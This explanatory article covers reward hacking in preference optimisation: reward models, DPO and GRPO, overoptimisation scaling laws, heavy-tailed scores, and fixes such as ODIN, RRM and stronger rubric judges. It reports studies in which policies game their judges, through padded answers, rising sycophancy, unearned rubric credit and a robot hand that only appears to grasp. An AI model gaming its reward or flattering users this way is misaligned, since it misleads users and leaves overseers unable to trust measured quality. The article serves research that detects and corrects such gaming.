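# Reward hacking in preference optimisation and defences against it

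## How does preference optimisation work, and what is reward hacking?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training an AI model, usually a language model, on judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it when they cannot define exactly what makes an output good but can choose the better of two, as with helpful replies, summaries or research plans. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose standard form dates from 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning leading language models.

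Preference optimisation trains a model to raise a proxy score, a number that stands in for quality. The score comes from a judge, which can be a person, a language model instructed to grade, or a model that predicts people's choices. Every judge makes mistakes, and reward hacking means raising the score through those mistakes instead of through better work.

### From comparisons to a score

Preference optimisation starts with comparisons, in which a language model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt and a person or another model picks the better one. Scores on a scale would give more information per answer, but Casper and colleagues note that people calibrate them poorly and find them harder to give than a simple choice. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked between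 four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so about 33,000 prompts gave roughly 200,000 comparisons or more.

People cannot keep up with the number of outputs a model writes during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model links those numbers to choices:

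$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A about 82% of the time. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. That is 0.20 if the labeller picked A and 1.70 if the labeller picked B. Training narrows the gap much more after a choice of B than it widens it after a choice of A. If labellers choose A only 70% of the time, the gap settles at about 0.85.

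Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the same labels as well as 2.0 and 0.5, so a score of 2.0 is not a grade on any fixed scale. Giving each output a single number also ranks all outputs in one order, so if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences.

### The objective

Next comes the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective like this:

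$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an output that the policy π generates for it, and π_ref is the reference model, which is the model before preference optimisation. The first term is the average proxy score. The second is a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Casper and colleagues add that language models trained without it have often ended up writing nonsense.

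This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model writes A and B from the earlier example half the time each. At β = 1, the best policy writes A 82% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.5, it writes A 95% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A exceed three million to one, even though the predicted preference is only 82 to 18. If the reward model is wrong and B is the better answer, a policy trained at β = 0.1 will still almost never write B.

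### Reinforcement learning, selection and direct methods

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The InstructGPT team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the version that produced the data, and removes any benefit from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. This is called clipping. On seven robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, training with clipping averaged 0.82, while training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

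Clipping limits how much the model can change in a single step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change, so the InstructGPT team also applied the KL penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word).

PPO compares each output's score with a learned estimate of the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares it with the average for a group of outputs to the same question. The policy writes the group, 64 outputs in that project, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 become about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, and so do scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. When a group is nearly tied, small errors by the judge therefore get as much weight as real differences do in other groups.

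Users of GRPO differ on whether to penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* kept this penalty, known as the KL term, but its iterative version resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty covers only the drift since the last reset. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a GRPO variant on mathematics problems, drops the KL term to encourage exploration. Dropping the term is easier to defend when the reward depends only on a correct final answer than when it depends on someone's opinion.

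In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n outputs from a model without training it further and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports results for n up to 2,048 and compares the method with PPO. At the same average reward, human labellers found summaries from the two methods similar in quality, but PPO had moved further from the starting model in KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly two different methods have optimised the proxy score.

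Direct methods do without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution above also runs backwards: if scores determine the best policy, a policy implies scores. Apart from a constant that cancels in any comparison, the implied score of an output is β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Substituting this for r in the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy straight from labelled pairs, with w the preferred output and l the rejected one:

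$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\, \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no fresh outputs during training and no separate model to score them. With models of up to six billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. But the policy itself now encodes the fitted scores, including their errors.

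Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also removed the reference model. SimPO's implied score is the average log-probability per token, times a constant, and the preferred output has to outscore the rejected one by a set margin. Removing the reference model saves memory, but it also removes the explicit penalty for drift. Meng and colleagues found that KL divergence stayed low anyway, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns, however, that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, but GPT-4 Turbo picks the winner on both benchmarks, so these gains reflect a judge model's preferences. Votes by human users on Chatbot Arena are better evidence of what people like, and they put a SimPO-trained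 model first among those under ten billion parameters.

### Other judges in the same place

The objective does not require r to come from a model of human choices. A developer can prompt a language model to act as a judge that compares two outputs or scores one. The prompt may include a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one to produce a score, so an answer that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria gets 0.7. An AI reviewer is a judge that scores papers in imitation of scientific peer review. Any of these can supply the labels for DPO, the reward for GRPO or the ranking for best-of-n.

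Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe all such judges as compressing something complicated that people want into a simpler signal. The mistakes differ by source. A policy trained on AI feedback can exploit the blind spots of the model that gave the feedback. Automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, are harder to exploit, but a lucky guess with an invented justification passes as easily as sound reasoning. With a rubric, anything missing from the list gets no reward.

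### What counts as reward hacking

Goodhart's law describes the general problem: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Answers that sound knowledgeable may well be better on average when nobody is optimising for how they sound, but the connection weakens once a policy is rewarded for sounding knowledgeable. Overoptimisation means continuing to optimise past the point where a rising proxy score stops bringing higher quality. Researchers have located this point in experiments.

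One example of reward hacking from 2026 is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which appeared in several versions of the chatbot. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. The policy learned to mention them, which a reader might have found charming in any single answer. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on the resulting outputs, which reinforced the habit.

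Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, across all policies that choose at random between outputs, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Even a proxy that ranks every output correctly can fail this condition. For example, three essays might have true qualities of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy scores of 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle essay has a quality of 2 and a proxy score of 1. If it instead writes the best essay 40% of the time and the worst 60%, its average proxy score rises to 1.2 while its average quality falls to 1.2.

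So a harmful step exists even here, but training need not take it, because the policy with the highest possible proxy score always writes the best essay. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a test closer to practice, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with lower true reward than the policy it started from. This test is lenient, since a policy that gains ten points of real quality and then loses eight by flattering the judge would still pass.

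### Where score and quality come apart

The proxy score can part from quality at three places, and a repair at one of them may do nothing for the others.

Casper and colleagues point out that reward models learn what people approve of, which is not always what benefits them. In one example, developers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover in the viewers' line of sight, because this looked the same as grasping on a flat image. Casper and colleagues also cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with no time limit. Collecting more labels from the same people would measure their preferences more precisely but would not correct their misjudgements.

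Labels may also differ from what judges prefer. Judges get tired, and those paid per example have a reason to hurry. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had been equally close and labellers had chosen independently, each would have picked the more popular output about 84% of the time. Instructions also affect labels. The InstructGPT team told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about.

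A choice between two options also doesn't show how much better the winner is. Casper and colleagues imagine evaluators who always value one option at 1. They value the other at 10 when they recognise its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The second option is worth four times as much on average but loses 60% of the comparisons.

Finally, the fitted reward model may generalise wrongly from the labels. Many scoring rules fit the same comparisons but can give very different scores to outputs unlike any in the data. Casper and colleagues count this as a fundamental problem because it can arise even when every label is correct. It is also the only one of the three problems that a second reward model, fitted to the same labels, has much chance of exposing. The two models' scores may differ where the data leave the answer open, but both models will tend to learn any error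 the labels share.

Research output is a hard case at all three places. A labeller can check a summary against its source in minutes, but it may take months of experiments to learn whether an idea is fruitful, and training needs labels before then. A reviewer can immediately assess presentation, such as clear structure, a confident abstract and the right related work. But the reviewer mostly can't tell from the text whether the experiment ran as described, and so is in much the same position as the people watching the robotic hand.

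Experts are also scarce. Forty contractors could rank tens of thousands of answers to everyday requests, but only a handful of people may be competent to judge a specialised research plan, and they are busy. Developers then have to rely on few labels or on less expert ones. A bold proposal whose value only 40% of reviewers recognise will lose to a safe one, as in the example of the two options. Because good research is supposed to be new, the most important papers are likely to differ most from the reward model's training data.

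## Why can quality fall while the predicted score keeps rising?

Picking the output with the highest proxy score favours outputs that the proxy overrates. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, each truly worth 5 points, and a judge scores them with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will average about 7.5, and the extra 2.5 points are all error. If the answers' true quality instead varies as much as the judge's error does, the highest score will be about 3.5 points above average, and only about half of that lead will reflect better quality.

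Random error of this kind makes winners disappointing, but drawing more candidates still raises quality, just more slowly than it raises the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to gather among the highest scores. Say that 99% of a model's answers get exactly the score they deserve, spread evenly between 0 and 9. The other 1% use some trick, such as inventing an impressive result, that earns a 10 from the judge although the answer is worthless. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

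| Answers drawn (n) | Proxy score of the winner | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are trick answers, which are bad but which a judge scores above all others, and the judge ranks the rest correctly. If the judge picks the best of ten answers, the chance that it picks a trick answer is just under 10%. With 100 answers, the chance rises to 63%. Yet the same judge would choose correctly on about 98% of random pairs.

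Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this. Best-of-n can lose true quality as n grows only if average quality falls somewhere as the proxy score rises. The highest scores matter most, since at n = 64 about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall of true quality inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. By Gui and colleagues' theorem, the fall also depends on the judge, since drawing more outputs can't reduce quality if average quality never drops as the judge's score rises.

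Repeated selection can lower performance even when the scoring errors are random. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a system that tries out changes to itself, scores them on a fresh sample of tasks, and keeps the best one if it appears to help. If every change is slightly harmful, some will still score well by luck and be adopted. Suppose each change lowers performance by half a point and the system adopts one in 20% of rounds. Performance then drops by 0.1 points a round on average, even though every adopted change showed a measured gain. Trying more changes per round speeds up the decline, and a larger sample of tasks slows it.

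### The founding experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to fit a curve would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labellers with a "gold" model, the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of outputs and labelled the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

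They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the policy's gold score, which is its average score from the gold model. The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and both measure the gain over that policy:

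$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

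For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n. An output that scores higher than a fraction u of the model's outputs becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

That is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this widely used formula is only an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice in n draws. That condition should hold for a research plan several pages long, but not for a yes-or-no answer.

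### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

With the invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2 (4 nats, or about n = 147), where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. At d = 4, where the developer draws about 24 million outputs per prompt, the gain is 4 × (1 − 1) = 0. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than the one it started from.

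With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning peak would be at d = e³, or about 20, which is a KL divergence of 403 nats. That doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately for each method, and KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two. When they compared them at equal proxy scores instead, the gold scores looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

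The exponential also makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to predict. If b were 0.3 instead of 0.25, it would move from 403 nats to 106, while the best-of-n peak would move only from 4 nats to 2.8. A developer who estimated b early in a training run could easily misjudge when to stop.

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. In the reinforcement learning fits, a hardly depended on the proxy's size, while b shrank steadily as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas collecting four times as many improved it substantially. Even 2,000 comparisons could be hard to collect for specialised research plans, though the threshold may well differ for newer models.

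Gao and colleagues suggest that a and b reflect different kinds of error. Random error means that part of every gain in proxy score is luck, which lowers a. They attribute b mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where longer answers are better.

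Fresh labels should help with the second kind. Suppose developers split a run of distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on newly labelled outputs before each stage. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the formula gives a total gain of d(a − b log d + b log k), which is b·d·log k more than a single run would give. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the stages become too short. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Researchers later used the same synthetic setting to test ensembles of reward models.

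### When a small drift guarantees nothing

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that keeping a policy close to the reference model can fail completely as a safeguard when the proxy score is heavy-tailed, although Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that staying close is enough. A score is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, so extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare.

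Suppose the reference model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, so only one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes one of those outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model has an average score more than 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.15 nats, which is less than the divergence from picking the better of two outputs. Rarer, higher-scoring outputs can produce a similar gain with even less divergence. If the policy instead writes outputs that score above one million once in every 100,000 answers, it still gains more than 10 points, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats.

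A policy can raise its average predicted score by putting slightly more probability on responses with extreme scores. If those scores are the judge's errors, the policy's real quality has not improved. When the score distribution has a heavy tail, this shift can require very little KL divergence, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee that any of the gain is real. A light tail makes the required divergence larger. For example, if the chance of a score exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 10 points this way would take about 10 nats, however extreme the scores were.

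Kwa and colleagues show only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. They also prove that, by contrast, if the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the larger model would overrate, and the best one they found scored only about 2 points above normal. The chat model they used as a reference was so unlikely to write this input that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from that model and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. They couldn't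 search every possible text, so a more damaging input may exist.

Heavy tails still seem to be more a potential problem than a known feature of current reward models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had to create them artificially for the experiments in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, for example by raising a reward model's scores to the eighth power. They also show that best-of-n avoids the most extreme version of the problem. It can make no output more than n times as likely as before, so for a wide family of heavy tails the average proxy score can grow only as a power of log n. Even so, in Gui and colleagues' analysis, heavy-tailed errors eventually bring the quality of best-of-n winners back down to that of a random output.

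If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors and quality are not independent. Gui and colleagues show that quality keeps rising with n when errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every output. But if a judge scores good answers consistently and poor ones erratically, the very highest scores come mostly from poor answers that were overrated by chance, and best-of-n can end up worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where quality fell in this way, the judge still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

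### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct methods such as DPO also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL penalty. As a stand-in for true quality, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

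For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. Policies with a loose KL penalty often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and got worse over the rest. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimisation, and under IPO its win rate declined little or not at all.

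Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape they found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their formula. The experiment is therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but weak evidence about which formula is right.

The cause in DPO is partly different from that in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new outputs and the reward model may overrate them. DPO trains only on the outputs in its dataset. Its loss depends only on how the policy's preference between the two outputs in each pair has changed, so it doesn't control what happens to all the other outputs.

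Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers. The dataset compares the first two answers twice, and each is preferred once. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two answers minimises the loss, but so does one that puts all its probability on the third answer, which no one has judged. In a small simulated task, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences not in the data.

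A developer can't easily detect this fall in quality from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, win rate had no visible relation to the training loss or to how accurately the policy's implied scores predicted the labelled preferences.

### Tests on newer models

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, outputs have true qualities that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all outputs suits any given prompt. A policy that learns from M comparisons and moves at most K nats from the reference model can then gain no more than

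$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The amount of comparison data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and give no information about the quality of the rest, so the policy can't do better than pick the best suitable output among those 2M. The expected best of m draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log m. The useful amount of drift therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. By this bound, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of drift, or about ten times as many draws in best-of-n.

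To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 outputs per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. These peaks grew roughly as the square root of log M, far more slowly than M or its square root. For the smallest proxy, though, plain log M fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square root of log M. Randomly changing a third of the labels did not alter the overall pattern. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or on a policy that undergoes training.

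Gui and colleagues tested real reward models on tasks whose answers a computer can verify, so they needed no gold model. They paired 13 reward models with five benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code, with 32 outputs per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, outputs in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as average. All six exceptions were in code generation. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and had lost 6 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Another, InternLM2-7B, reduced correctness from the second draw onwards and lost 17 points.

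This suggests that quality rarely falls at modest values of n, at least where answers can be checked. Quality could still fall at higher values, because errors confined to the top 0.1% of outputs would rarely appear in 32 draws.

In the same data, a judge's ordinary accuracy at ranking outputs was almost as good as a purpose-built measure at predicting where limiting n would help. Accuracy was a much poorer guide in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which covers policies trained to write stories. The judges were language models that compared two stories. Some gave only a verdict, while the "thinking" judges reasoned in writing first. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, labelled the judges' training data and then rated the policies.

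The thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained policies with a higher peak gold rating. Even for a single thinking judge, a version saved partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as format, so Raychev and colleagues do not claim that reasoning caused the difference. Accuracy helped in Gui and colleagues' data but was misleading here. One plausible reason is that best-of-n draws from a fixed model, whereas training changes the outputs the judge has to compare. Accuracy on the original stories may be a poor guide to accuracy on the stories a policy writes after hundreds of updates.

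Results also differ on whether larger policies peak sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With a thinking judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while their two smaller policies were still near their best at about step 460. Larger policies may just reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Even so, a developer who sets the number of training steps in advance can train a larger policy past its peak.

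### What a synthetic gold score leaves out

Apart from Gui and colleagues' verifiable tasks, these experiments use a model's score in place of a person's judgement. The biggest gap, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that their set-up captures the proxy's mistakes in predicting the gold model but not labellers' mistakes about what they want. The gold model learned from labellers, so an answer that fools people is likely to get a high gold score too. In that case, true quality would start to fall before the gold score does.

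Weaknesses shared by the proxy and gold models have the same effect. A policy that exploits one raises both scores, so the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies were all versions of GPT-3, and all of Raychev and colleagues' models came from the Qwen3 family. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk of shared weaknesses by pairing a gold model based on Llama with proxies based on Qwen3.

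The gold score can also underestimate quality. The gold model is itself trained on data, and a heavily optimised policy writes outputs unlike that data, so part of a measured fall could be the gold model's own error. The point where the gold score peaks is therefore not a reliable estimate of when human readers would stop seeing improvement.

The stories in Raychev and colleagues' experiments show how much a gold score can miss. In one setting they examined closely, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy at its peak began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time is unlikely to penalise this repetition, but anyone who read ten of the stories would notice it. They also had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42 pairs, which is not a clear difference.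 No human readers took part.

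## What do judges wrongly reward, and can that be corrected?

Some errors are common among judges. Reward models tend to overrate answers that are long, polished or agreeable, and language models that grade with a rubric tend to give credit for a passing mention where the rubric requires a specific claim. Researchers have fixes for most of these errors, but a policy that can no longer exploit one error may learn to exploit another. A fix is therefore more convincing if it also works against errors its designers did not plan for.

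### Length, format and agreement

Preference data often favours length because people tend to choose the longer of two answers, sometimes because it contains more and sometimes because it only looks more thorough. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. The data can also favour bold text, bullet points, emojis and stock openings in the same way. It favours agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, when labellers prefer an answer that shares the user's mistaken view to one that corrects it.

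*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far ordinary training amplifies these preferences. PPO training lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's average answer on a summarising task from 142 tokens to 341, but the answers' word overlap with reference summaries hardly rose. A separate run tested whether the model would stick to a correct answer when the user disagreed. Its sycophancy rate rose from 34% to 68% during training, while its helpfulness score rose from 45 to 79, so a developer who tracked only helpfulness would have missed the increase in sycophancy.

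Polish can mislead a judge even when it adds no length. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers in which one is well written but has a factual or logical flaw, or misses part of the task. Depending on the model, the flawed answer scored at least as high as the good one in 12% to 29% of pairs.

The simplest correction for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each token, but the developer has to guess the amount. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for every 100 extra words, and 0.1 of that reflects useful content. A penalty of 0.2 points per 100 words would remove exactly the error, but nobody knows the split in advance. ODIN, a method from 2024, avoids the guess by training two scores together, one to track length and the other to be unrelated to it. The policy then learns from the second. In Beigi and colleagues'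 comparison, ODIN cut the average answer from 341 tokens to 192 without reducing overlap with the reference summaries, which suggests that most of the added length was padding.

Both repairs need someone to name the error first. Liu, Xiong and colleagues wanted one that covers every artefact that has nothing to do with the prompt, including artefacts nobody has spotted. Their method, RRM, makes new training pairs out of old answers. For each prompt, it takes the preferred and the rejected answer and adds four answers that people wrote or models generated for two other prompts, chosen at random. These six answers form 15 pairs, and RRM labels them by three rules:

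- If both answers belong to the prompt (one pair), the original human label stands.
- If only one answer belongs to the prompt (eight pairs), that answer wins.
- If neither answer belongs to the prompt (six pairs), the label is a tie.

Suppose bold text appears mostly in preferred answers. In the eight mixed pairs, the answer that fits the prompt is preferred whether or not it has bold text, and in the six ties bold text doesn't affect the label. A reward model that relies on bold text will get many of the new pairs wrong, so training pushes it to use the prompt.

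RRM raised the accuracy of a judge built on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The effect on policies was larger. Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained one DPO policy with the ordinary reward model and another with the corrected one. The second policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% for the first, and scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.27. Language models judge the responses on both benchmarks, so people may not notice part of the gain.

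RRM can't do much about sycophancy. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote, so when RRM pairs a flattering answer with someone else's question, the answer is merely off topic. RRM also labels two off-topic answers as a tie, which teaches the reward model to treat them as equal even if one is accurate and the other invented. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, a method that generates answers differing in a quality that should count and adds them to the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of spurious features and Crome as strengthening the influence of the right ones. Crome might therefore help with sycophancy, but only if a developer lists accuracy among the qualities that should count.

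### Errors in rubric judges

A rubric seems to leave less room for such biases, because the judge answers narrow questions instead of giving an overall impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. After comparing several judges, they trained with a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, and its grades played no part in training.

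Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were wrong acceptances, which are the errors a policy can exploit. In science, it wrongly accepted 20% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

To test whether the policy exploited the training judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to accept every 25 training steps and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the policy's new credit was unearned by the end of training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These figures are conservative, because a single lenient panel member could keep a criterion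 out of the count. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge in medicine.

The gains from the weak judge also did not carry over to HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

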